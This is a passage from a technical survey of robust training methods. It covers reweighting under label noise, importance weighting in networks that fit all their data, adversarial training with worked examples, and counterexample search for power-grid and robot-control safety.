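Wrong labels are a serious problem even when developers know the groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) randomly flipped up to 30% of the training labels in Waterbirds. It compared group DRO with a method that corrects labels using similar images and with the paper's own method, POTER. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

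| Method | No flipped labels | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Label correction | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Mislabelled examples can far outnumber the real members of a small group. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 images of landbirds over land and 56 of waterbirds over land. If 30% of the labels are wrong and developers use them to form groups, the "waterbirds over land" group will contain about 1,050 landbirds and only about 39 real waterbirds.

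POTER weights training images by their similarity to a reference set rather than by their loss. The reference set is built from the rare groups in a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. POTER compares each training image with the reference images that have the same label, using optimal transport, a method for moving one set of points onto another with the least total movement. Each image gets a score fᵢ, which is high if putting more weight on that image would increase the total movement, and a weight proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how unequal the weights are. A landbird over land mislabelled "waterbird" looks little like the reference waterbirds, so it gets a low weight. On clean data, real waterbirds over land received about ten times the weight they would have had under equal weighting.

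POTER's advantage over label correction was largest when Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the rare groups. As they raised the share of flipped labels in those groups from 10% to 60%, label correction's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. POTER still reached 78.3% at 60%. But it needs clean validation examples of every group, and the researchers say that how to handle a group missing from the validation set remains an open question.

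Mathematical guarantees still cover only simple models. *DORO* proves that the best solution to its objective is close to the best solution on clean data. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that nobody has shown that the DORO algorithm finds that solution. They give an efficient algorithm for when an adversary has replaced a share ε of the training data. Its error is at most proportional to √ε, so cutting the contamination to a quarter halves the bound. The proof covers only convex losses and models that depend on a weighted sum of the inputs, which excludes neural networks with hidden layers.

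Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, take a step towards neural networks by allowing a non-convex loss. They prove that, even with arbitrary label errors, their version of group DRO achieves a loss within a constant factor of the best achievable worst-group loss. The model is a single neuron, and the algorithm has to know each example's group.

### Networks that fit every training point

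Even when the labels are clean, reweighting can fail if the network is large enough to fit them all. A loss of zero stays zero whatever its weight, which is why group DRO with standard settings improved results so little on the CelebA faces.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, with up to 256 times as much weight on one class as on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the models with different weights agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is somewhat inflated because it comes from comparing majority votes of nine runs, which removes much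 of the randomness.

The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels and when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. But BERT needed more than 100 passes before the effect of extreme weights settled. Developers usually stop after three or four, so weights may still matter in ordinary use.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain the effect with a short proof (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training). Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ and starts from θ = (0, 0, 0). It trains with squared loss on two examples:

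- input (1, 0, 0) with the answer 1
- input (0, 1, 1) with the answer 2

Each training step adds some multiple of (1, 0, 0) and some multiple of (0, 1, 1) to the parameters, so θ always has the form (a, b, b). The weights affect only the sizes of these multiples. Only (1, 1, 1) has this form and fits both examples, so every weighting that brings the loss to zero ends there. The parameters (1, 2, 0) also fit both examples, but no weighting leads to them. If the right answer for the new input (0, 0, 1) is 0, the model will wrongly predict 1 under every weighting that brings the loss to zero.

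The proof works for any linear model whose training inputs are linearly independent, even if the example weights change during training. The 2022 paper extends it to very wide neural networks, provided the example weights converge to positive values. With the losses normally used for classification, the model's parameters grow without limit, but the decision boundary can still converge. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) had already linked the fading effect of the weights to this boundary. In the linear case, the boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points of either class, so its position depends on where the points are and not on their weights.

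A penalty on large parameters can restore the effect of the weights, but only if it stops the network from fitting the data. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a wide network with a penalty still gets its training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most a multiple of √ε. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, in which group DRO needed a penalty thousands of times larger than usual. The weights are also hard to interpret, because their effect depends on the size of the penalty. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore the effect at all.

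Changing the loss function is another option. Some losses require a larger margin on small groups, which moves the boundary away from those groups' examples. Others fall towards zero more slowly as the margin grows, which makes the final boundary of a linear classifier depend on the weights given to the examples.

The proofs assume very wide networks and unlimited training, so they have little bearing on a model that stops training while it still makes many errors. The reasoning models in the previous section still failed many problems, so reweighting could probably affect them more.

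### Errors that all count the same

In classification, minimising a DRO objective may lead to the same model as minimising the average error. An error usually counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of e on the training points. CVaR can give each point at most 1/α times its normal weight, so it raises the error rate from e to e/α, up to a maximum of 1. With α = 5%, error rates of 1% and 2% become 20% and 40%, and the classifier with the lower ordinary error rate still scores better. All classifiers with error rates of 5% or more score 100%.

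Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for a broad family of DRO objectives, including the KL ball, choosing a model by its reweighted pass-or-fail results is the same as choosing it by its ordinary failure rate. This affects any safety requirement that developers record only as pass or fail. Measuring the violation in megawatts avoids the problem, because an overload of 100 MW then counts for more than one of 1 MW.

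Training normally uses a smooth loss instead of counting errors, so DRO can still change the classifier. But Hu and colleagues showed that, for models with a single numerical output, ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle on any solution that DRO training settles on. A steeper loss reacts more strongly to outliers. In regression, where developers use the same loss for training and testing, this can protect against distribution shift. In classification, it may lower the largest smooth losses without preventing any errors.

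In their experiments with linear classifiers on eight datasets, DRO on single points always had a higher ordinary error rate than ordinary training. They instead reweighted whole classes or subclasses chosen by the user. On census records, this reduced the error rate under the worst shift between classes from 30.4% to 19.1%, but raised the ordinary error rate from 15.3% to 18.7%. DRO on single points left the worst-shift error rate at 30.4%.

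Hanselle and colleagues still cite this result in 2026, and it fits their finding that exponential weights on single images did not help. DRO can still change a classifier in practice. In the *DORO* experiments, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 12.5 percentage points and lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. The researchers had selected each model by its worst-group accuracy, which may explain part of the gain.

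### Groups that miss the real failures

Reweighting groups helps only if the groups separate the dangerous inputs from the harmless ones. Suppose a pedestrian detector's training data includes a group of 1,000 daytime street scenes, ten of which contain a person in a wheelchair. If the detector misses all ten and makes no other mistakes, the group's error rate is 1%. Group DRO would give more weight to a group of night scenes with scattered errors in 2% of images.

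Even well-chosen groups are expensive to label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, and that developers often lack these labels. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) says that the usual way of tuning group DRO does not extend directly to cases where most group labels are missing.

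One way round this is to guess the groups from a model's mistakes. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested Just Train Twice on four datasets, with equal tuning for every method. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1%, hardly better than the 73.5% of ordinary training. Giving each class equal weight, without group labels in training, reached 76.2%.

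All of these methods used group labels to choose the final model. When the researchers chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. POTER also depends on a validation set with group labels, so developers still have to know which groups to worry about.

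### Rebalancing and early stopping

Developers who have group labels may not need DRO. Idrissi and colleagues compared DRO with two simple ways of balancing the data: sampling equally often from each group, and discarding examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
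| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal draws | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Discarding examples | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, the same exception Sagawa and colleagues found. On the other three datasets, discarding examples did slightly better on average, and each pass through the data took about an eighth as long.

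On Waterbirds, balancing the groups by discarding data keeps 224 of the 4,795 training images. Discarding can work better than reweighting because it changes which points are present, and those points determine the boundary of a network that fits every training point. Byrd and Lipton also found that discarding images of one class changed a network's predictions, and that reweighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves the advantage of discarding for one case, a maximum-margin classifier on heavy-tailed data. But if the smallest group has three examples, discarding leaves only three in every group.

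Early stopping preserves the effect of the weights by ending training before the network fits every training example. Idrissi and colleagues found that early stopping matters a great deal for equal draws, while discarding examples gives stable results even in long training runs. Choosing when to stop again requires a validation set with group labels. Zhai and colleagues also cite two large comparisons on more realistic data in which reweighting methods rarely beat ordinary training, even with early stopping.

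### What the dataset must contain

Reweighting can reduce a danger only if the training set contains examples of it, with correct labels and a loss that reflects the harm. Random collection may not provide any. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300,000 random samples to have a 95% chance of including a danger that occurs once in 100,000 cases. Even with a handful of examples, the network may learn little about others of the same kind, as happened with the waterbirds on land backgrounds.

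For reweighting to work, wrong labels have to be rarer than dangerous examples. Suppose one example in 1,000 is dangerous and one label in 100 is wrong. A dataset of 100,000 examples then contains about 100 dangerous examples and 1,000 wrong labels. If most of both have high losses, CVaR would emphasise both and DORO might discard both. In that case, people could instead check the one or two thousand examples with the highest losses by hand, correcting the wrong labels and keeping the dangerous examples.

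The loss also has to rise with the harm. The violation function does this better than squared error, but reweighting has no further effect once no training point breaks a limit.

At that stage only new inputs can help, and which inputs are added matters more than how many. Idrissi and colleagues question the usual advice to collect more data, because discarding most of the common examples often improved performance on the worst group. On the one-load grid, a single new training example at 80.5 MW would expose the spike.

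## Searching for the worst input near each training point

Developers rarely know in advance where a new training example is needed. Adversarial training automates the search. Before each update, an algorithm searches near a training point for an input on which the current model does worse, and the model is then trained on that input.

Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which can change their answer after alterations too small for a person to notice. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, give the standard objective, which dates from 2018. Averaged over N training points, it is

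min over θ of (1/N) Σ [ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) ].

The allowed set S(xᵢ) usually contains every input that differs from xᵢ by at most ε in each coordinate. The inner maximisation searches this set for the worst input, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on that input. The correct answer yᵢ stays the same, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

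### One training step

A deep network has no simple formula for its worst input, so training approximates it by projected gradient search. The search starts at or near xᵢ and repeats

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ)) ).

The gradient ∇ shows whether increasing each coordinate would raise or lower the loss. The search moves every coordinate by a step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a coordinate is now outside the allowed set, the projection Π moves it to the nearest permitted value.

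Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and predicts class +1 when the score is positive. The training point (0.5, 0.2) belongs to class +1 and scores 0.8. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.06, one training step goes as follows:

1. The loss rises when x₁ falls and x₂ rises, so the search moves to (0.44, 0.26).
2. The next move leads to (0.38, 0.32), outside the allowed set. Projection returns the point to (0.40, 0.30), where the score is 0.5.
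3. Training treats (0.40, 0.30) as an ordinary example of class +1. With the common logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, the weights change from (2, −1) to about (2.15, −0.89).

The lowest score in the allowed set rises from 0.5 to 0.59.

On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues use the customary ε of 8/255, or eight of a pixel's 255 brightness increments. They search in ten steps of 2/255 each. Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with the search takes roughly eleven times as much computation as training without it.

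### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Let a linear classifier have the score w·x + b, and let y be +1 or −1. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. A change δ in the input alters the margin by y Σ wⱼδⱼ. If no δⱼ may exceed ε in size, this sum is lowest when δⱼ = −ε y sign(wⱼ), which gives

worst margin = m − ε Σ |wⱼ|.

In the example, this is 0.8 − 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.5, the value that the search found.

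The formula shows why tiny changes can do much harm in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, changing one value by 8/255 shifts the score by only 0.0003, but changing every value by that amount in the worst direction shifts it by 0.96. Adversarial training reduces this effect by favouring classifiers whose weights have a small total size.

### Moving points or reweighting them

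Reweighting and adversarial training both replace the mean loss with a maximum, but over different things:

- Reweighting: max over q in Q of Σ qᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)
- Adversarial training: Σ (1/N) max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ)

Adversarial training keeps every weight at 1/N but changes the inputs, so it can find a spike that reweighting would miss.

Suppose the generator in the one-load example already runs at its maximum, so the violation is positive on the spike between 80.1 and 80.9 MW and zero everywhere else. The search follows the gradient to increase the violation, staying within 0.5 MW of each training point. At 80 MW the gradient is zero, so a search that starts exactly there never moves. A random start between 79.5 and 80.5 MW lands on the spike 40% of the time, and the search can then climb towards the peak. The chance is the same for the training point at 81 MW. After ten passes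 through the data, the probability that all 20 searches have missed the spike is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000.

Adversarial training still averages the loss over the training points, so very poor performance near one point among 80,000 has little influence on training. Combining the search with reweighting towards the worst points can help, as it did in the image experiments by Hanselle and colleagues.

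### Transport distances

Distributionally robust optimisation can move points as well as reweight them if it measures the distance between distributions by transport cost. The training distribution puts probability 1/N on each training point. Turning it into another distribution means moving some of this probability, at a cost of c(x, x′) per unit moved from x to x′. The transport cost is the smallest total cost of doing so. When c is the ordinary distance between inputs, the transport cost is the Wasserstein distance.

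A KL ball around the training set contains only reweighted versions of it, whereas a transport ball also contains distributions over new inputs. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, give the largest mean loss within a transport budget r as

min over λ > 0 of { λr + (1/N) Σ max over x′ of [ ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) − λ c(xᵢ, x′) ] }.

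Here λ sets the penalty for moving a point, so a point moves farther only if the extra loss outweighs the extra penalty. With four training points and a Wasserstein radius of r = 0.1, all four could move by 0.1, or one could move by 0.4 while the others stay put. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, no such move can raise the mean loss by more than Lr.

Adversarial training is the special case in which movement is free up to a distance of ε and infinitely expensive beyond it. A softer version charges a finite price beyond ε, so a point can leave the allowed set if a much worse input lies just outside. Birrell and Shen report that earlier experiments found this softer version more robust, and that adding reweighting improved it further. With KL reweighting, the objective becomes

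min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ ln( (1/N) Σ exp(Mᵢ/λ) ) },

where Mᵢ is the maximum over x′ for training point i in the previous formula. The logarithm is the soft maximum from exponential reweighting, applied to the moved points.

Birrell and Shen also prove how well such training generalises. Let V be the lowest worst-case mean loss that any model in a given family can reach under the true distribution P, and let Vₙ be the same quantity for n independent samples from P. If losses lie between 0 and β, then for transport alone

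P(V − Vₙ ≥ 2Dₙ + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/β²),

and the same bound holds for Vₙ − V. With β = 1, n = 50,000 and 95% confidence in one direction, t is about 0.0055. The other term, Dₙ, measures how flexible the family of models is. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, under suitable assumptions, but for a large neural network it is likely to be far bigger than t. The researchers also prove that the model that does best on the samples is close to the best under P.

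Earlier guarantees did not cover the softer costs, or moving and reweighting points at the same time. The new guarantees require the loss to change at a limited rate, and the version with reweighting applies only to classification. They still bound only the average loss over samples from P that have each moved a short distance.

### Safety rules for a robot

The search can maximise a measure of rule violation instead of the error relative to the labels. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) trained networks to imitate movements while obeying rules such as "always stay away from this obstacle". They converted each rule into a number that is zero when the whole movement obeys it. They could calculate this number for any input, so altered inputs needed no new demonstrations.

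For each rule, the training set contained 100 simulated movements. The inputs were the start, the goal and the positions of three objects. One network was trained to follow the rule only at the training points, while another was trained using a ten-step search for the worst input within 0.01 of each training point. The table gives the average violation on 20 unseen inputs.

| Rule | Imitation only | Rule at training points | Rule with search |
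|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an obstacle | 0.0605 | 0.0272 | 0.0192 |
| Visit two places | 0.1390 | 0.0413 | 0.0369 |
| Stay within bounds | 0.0286 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| Keep below a speed | 0.0089 | 0.0070 | 0.0069 |

For most rules, penalising violations at the training points brought most of the improvement. The exception was staying within bounds, where the search reduced the remaining violation about tenfold. Innes and Ramamoorthy suspect that few training movements crossed the bounds, so the network had little to learn from without a search. Twenty ordinary test inputs are too few to show how either network behaves in its worst case.

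### Counterexamples from anywhere in the domain

Adversarial training keeps the original label, so it can't move far. A photograph of a cat eventually stops showing a cat, and on a power grid even a small change in demand changes the cheapest generator outputs. If developers have a trusted source of correct answers, such as a solver or a simulator, they can search the whole domain instead:

1. Train the model on the current dataset.
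2. Search the domain for a counterexample, an input on which the model breaks the safety requirement.
3. Ask the trusted source for the correct answer.
4. Add the input and its answer to the dataset, and train again.

The loop ends when the search finds no more counterexamples. If the search is exhaustive, this proves that the model meets the domain requirement. Otherwise, there may still be counterexamples that the search missed.

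Such counterexamples can lie close to the training data. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, studied a network that predicts the voltages on a 14-bus grid. After training on 48,600 examples, its mean squared error on them was 0.0003, and never above 0.0004. Parker then looked for the smallest change to a training input that would make the network predict a voltage of at least 0.94, the lower limit, while the physical equations gave 0.90 or less. (Engineers scale these voltages so that 1.0 is the nominal value.)

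The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts across ten training points and nine buses. Most of the counterexamples it found changed only one or two inputs, and one changed a single generator's voltage by only 0.04. The network's mean squared error on the counterexamples and 23 inputs from a second search, which maximised the prediction error, was 0.7, more than 2,000 times the training average. Parker did not retrain the network but suggests adding training examples with voltages near the lower limit.

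### What dataset enrichment gained for a wind power hub

Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) did retrain their network in *Closing the Loop*. They modelled a planned wind power hub in the North Sea, where oscillations must die away quickly enough even if any one turbine fails. The damping ratio measures how quickly they die away, and it should stay above a threshold such as 3%. Calculating it requires a detailed simulation, so they trained a network to predict it from two power settings and two control settings.

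Random samples rarely show the network where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies. Only 0.7% of the test inputs had a damping ratio between 2.75% and 3.25%. The researchers tried three ways of adding about 200 simulated examples to an initial 625:

- Network-informed sampling pauses training after a third of the planned passes. It runs a million random inputs through the unfinished network, keeps those with predictions near 3%, and simulates 200 of them.
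- Verification-informed sampling uses a mixed-integer program, like the one for the grid networks. Around each of the 16 corners of the input domain, it finds a region where the network's verdict of "stable" or "unstable" provably does not change. It then draws 200 inputs from outside these regions.
- Directed walks use the simulator instead of the network. They start from examples fairly close to the boundary and follow the slope of the damping ratio until they reach it.

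The table shows the mean squared error for test inputs between 2.75% and 3.25%, averaged over 100 training runs. The second results column shows the effect of roughly doubling the initial sample to 1,296.

| Initial sample | 625 examples | 1,296 examples | Network-informed | Verification-informed | Directed walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 2.63 | 0.83 | 1.28 | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| Latin hypercube | 2.27 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 2.34 | 1.36 |
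| Uniform random | 1.94 | 1.63 | 1.19 | 1.56 | 0.86 |

Network-informed sampling reduced the error near the boundary by 38% to 51%. For the two random samples, it did at least about as well as doubling the data, with less than a third as many new simulations. For the regular grid, doubling was clearly better, although the test inputs also formed a regular grid, which favours that method. Directed walks were the most accurate overall, but each walk needs many simulator calculations.

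Verification-informed sampling was less effective because its provable regions covered only about 40% of the domain. With the regular grid, 74% of its new examples were comfortably stable, compared with 9% for network-informed sampling. Its poor result with the Latin hypercube comes from three of the 100 runs, which had errors above 19. Without them, the average error would be about 1.8, somewhat better than with no added examples.

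Stiasny and colleagues also tested training the network to match the simulator's slopes as well as its values, without adding examples. The slopes give the network information about the space between the training points. With the uniform sample, this reduced the error near the boundary to 0.57, lower than with any of the enrichment methods. The method needs a simulator that can supply slopes.

These figures are averages near the boundary. The two network-based loops choose inputs because they may be close to the boundary, not because the network is known to be wrong there. The experiment therefore shows that a few well-chosen examples can replace many random ones, but not how much the largest error fell. The researchers considered the simulator too complex for an exact search for the largest error.

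Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, use neural networks to judge the stability of families of power systems. After each round of training, they search for counterexamples and add them to the dataset, optionally with further samples around each one. If the search uses random samples, they draw new ones every round. Once a model passes, they test it on a much larger set that includes unfamiliar network layouts. Counterexamples from this final test should stay out of the training data so that the test remains independent.

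### Failures that the search misses

Gradient search finds a local maximum, which may not be the global one. The 26 unsuccessful attempts in Parker's study do not show that those voltages are safe, because the solver searched only locally and was designed for smooth functions, and a network with ReLU units is not smooth. Parker also held the loads fixed and expects that varying them would reveal worse failures.

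Random starts help less as the number of dimensions grows. In the one-load example, a random start landed on the spike 40% of the time. If a bump covered 40% of the allowed range in each of 99 loads, a random start would land on it with probability 0.4⁹⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

Sampling can be unreliable even with four inputs. Stiasny and colleagues used random samples to estimate how far around a corner of the domain the network's classification stayed the same, and compared the results with the exact answer. In one series of samples, the estimate improved suddenly at around the 1,100th point and then stayed the same up to the millionth. Another series needed several hundred thousand points to produce an equally good estimate.

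A model can also defeat the search without being safer, for example by adding randomness that makes the gradients misleading. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, excludes defences that rely on randomness when classifying, because attacks designed for such defences often break them. It tests the others with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

Even a perfect search covers only the allowed changes. If Parker's network had trained with changes of at most 0.01 per input, the search would not have reached the counterexample that needed a shift of 0.04. A larger ε covers more, but for images it may eventually allow changes that alter the correct label. For a self-driving car, the relevant changes are to whole scenarios, and for a language model they are to prompts, so both need other kinds of search.

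Searching near each training point also leaves most of a high-dimensional domain unsearched. If the search can change each of 99 loads by up to a tenth of its range, the neighbourhoods of 100,000 training points cover at most 6 × 10⁻⁶⁵ of the domain's volume. Training on these neighbourhoods may still improve the network's behaviour at the domain's boundary, where Venzke and colleagues found the worst violations, but it cannot guarantee safety there. Giraud and colleagues avoid this problem by training against a proved bound over the whole domain.

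### More data and a new kind of overfitting

Robust accuracy can require far more data than ordinary accuracy. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple linear classifier multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results to get its weights.

Trained on a single example, this classifier labels more than 99.9% of new inputs correctly. Each of the 10,000 features carries a weak signal of the correct label, and together they give a strong one. But the weights are mostly noise, so their total size Σ|wⱼ| is about 40,700, while the average margin is only 10,000. By the formula for linear classifiers, an attack that changes every feature by up to 0.5 lowers the margin by about 20,300, which makes nearly every answer wrong. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in the weights and brings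 their total size down to about 15,100. The same attack then lowers the margin by only about 7,500, and more than 99% of answers stay correct.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that other algorithms share this weakness with averaging. In a similar model, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number of examples that any algorithm needs for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

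Adversarial training also overfits in a way that ordinary accuracy does not reveal. Huang and colleagues describe this problem, called robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues identified in 2020. As training continues, the loss on the training set keeps falling and accuracy on unaltered test images remains stable, but accuracy on attacked test images gets worse. Developers therefore have to attack a separate validation set during training to know when to stop.

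Huang and colleagues describe synthetic images as arguably the most effective remedy so far. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, learns from the original training set and then produces millions of new examples. Huang and colleagues also trained classifiers to match some of the diffusion model's internal features, which improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images.

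### Robust accuracy in 2026

After years of work, image classifiers remain far less accurate under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinarily trained models. The table gives averages for three of the four tests. The last column includes only models for which Bunzel had the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model with exactly the same architecture.

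| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 75.3% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. The best ordinary model reached 99.5% on unaltered images. The loss of accuracy varies between robust models, and two of the 186 were slightly more accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with a matched architecture.

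A simple example shows why adversarial training may reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Suppose one feature matches the label (+1 or −1) 90% of the time, while another 100 features each average only 0.3 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the weak features gives 99.9% accuracy, but an attacker who can change each feature by 0.6 reverses their average and reduces accuracy to 0.1%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses it alone keeps 90% accuracy with or without the attack. Adversarial training moves a model towards the strong feature, so the model makes less use of the information in the weak ones.

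More data and computing power have helped, but the amounts needed rise steeply. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 model that reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The paper's fitted trend levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many. For models whose robustness can be proved, each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points.

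## Searching for the worst scenario in a simulator

The actions of a controller, such as the software that steers a car or balances a robot, affect the situations it meets next. Its worst case is therefore a whole scenario, made up of a starting state, an environment and the behaviour of everyone else in it. Developers look for bad scenarios in a simulator, where they can simulate thousands of crashes with the same car.

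### Why early actions matter

Let sₖ be the state at step k, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars, and let eₖ be any outside influence at that step, such as another driver's braking. The controller f chooses the action f(sₖ), and the simulator T computes the next state:

sₖ₊₁ = T(sₖ, f(sₖ), eₖ).

The input is now the starting state s₀ together with the whole sequence e₀, e₁, e₂, …, and its violation is the largest violation at any step. A ten-second scenario with 20 steps a second and two outside influences per step contains 400 numbers besides the starting state, about four times the number of loads on the 118-bus grid.

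Failure can become unavoidable before it happens, so checking each state separately is not enough. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall and has no room to steer, it has not yet collided, but it will. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, use the term viability kernel for the largest set of states from which a controller can avoid failure forever.

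Computing this set exactly takes an accurate model and a lot of computing power. Massiani and colleagues proved that a safety filter, which overrides a controller's dangerous actions, doesn't need to know most of the set. The filter only has to allow the safe action closest to the controller's choice and block any dangerous action that is closer. In a toy model of a hovering craft, 196 samples and four failures were enough to protect the craft in nearly every state where safety was possible, although the filter's estimate of the safe actions was 43% too small.

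Learning by imitation makes early mistakes harder to correct. *RobustVLA* (2025) studies robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It reports that one wrong movement can leave such a robot unable to recover, because the demonstrations it learned from seldom show how.

### Starting at the edge of the safe region

A simple way to make training harder is to choose difficult starting states. Cao, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, find them with a rough physics model:

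1. Approximate the system by linear equations and compute a simple controller for them.
2. Compute a safety envelope, an ellipsoid of states sᵀPs ≤ 1 that lies within the safety limits and that the simple controller never leaves, according to the linear equations.
3. Choose states spread over the boundary of the envelope, where sᵀPs = 1.
4. Start each training episode from one of these states. The learned controller adds its action to that of the simple controller.

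The envelope extends 1/√λ along each axis, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the matrix P. With two state variables and eigenvalues of 4 and 0.25, it extends 0.5 along one axis and 2 along the other. Four evenly spaced angles then give the starting states (0, 2), (0.5, 0), (0, −2) and (−0.5, 0).

Cao and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Only one of 170 training episodes from boundary states broke a safety limit, compared with 154 of 170 from random states. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the random states came from the box around the envelope. The envelope is a four-dimensional ellipsoid, which fills at most 31% of such a box, and the researchers acknowledge that many of the states outside the envelope were physically impossible to control.

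The tests after training are better evidence. With random friction added, the controller trained on boundary states kept the system inside the envelope from a much larger set of starting states than the one trained on random states. Tests on a simulated quadrotor drone gave a similar result. But without the simple physics-based controller, training on boundary states produced no safe starting states in the 400 episodes allowed, so the choice of starting states only partly explains the success.

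The number of boundary states also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At five angles per dimension, the cart and pole need 85 starting states, but a robot with 12 state variables would need about five million. The method leaves out later disturbances, and the linear equations may put the edge of the safe region in the wrong place.

### Learning where failures are likely

Without a physics model, developers can learn which starting states are dangerous from the agent's own failures, but a good agent hardly ever fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 attempts, far too rarely to train a failure predictor on its falls alone.

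They trained a network on data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which fell much more often. The network predicted the probability of failure from the starting state and the stage of training. To find a failure of the final agent, they drew many random starting states, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

They could also estimate the overall failure rate by importance sampling. If p(x) is the normal probability of a starting state x and f(x) is the probability of failure from it, the variance of the estimate depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x), where q is the sampling distribution. This sum is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). The predictor approximates f, and its errors make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as the predicted risk is never zero where failure is possible.

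The table shows how many episodes each method needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. For the driving agent, a failure meant hitting a wall.

| Task | Driving: random tests | Driving: predictor | Humanoid: random tests | Humanoid: predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3 (95% confidence) | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

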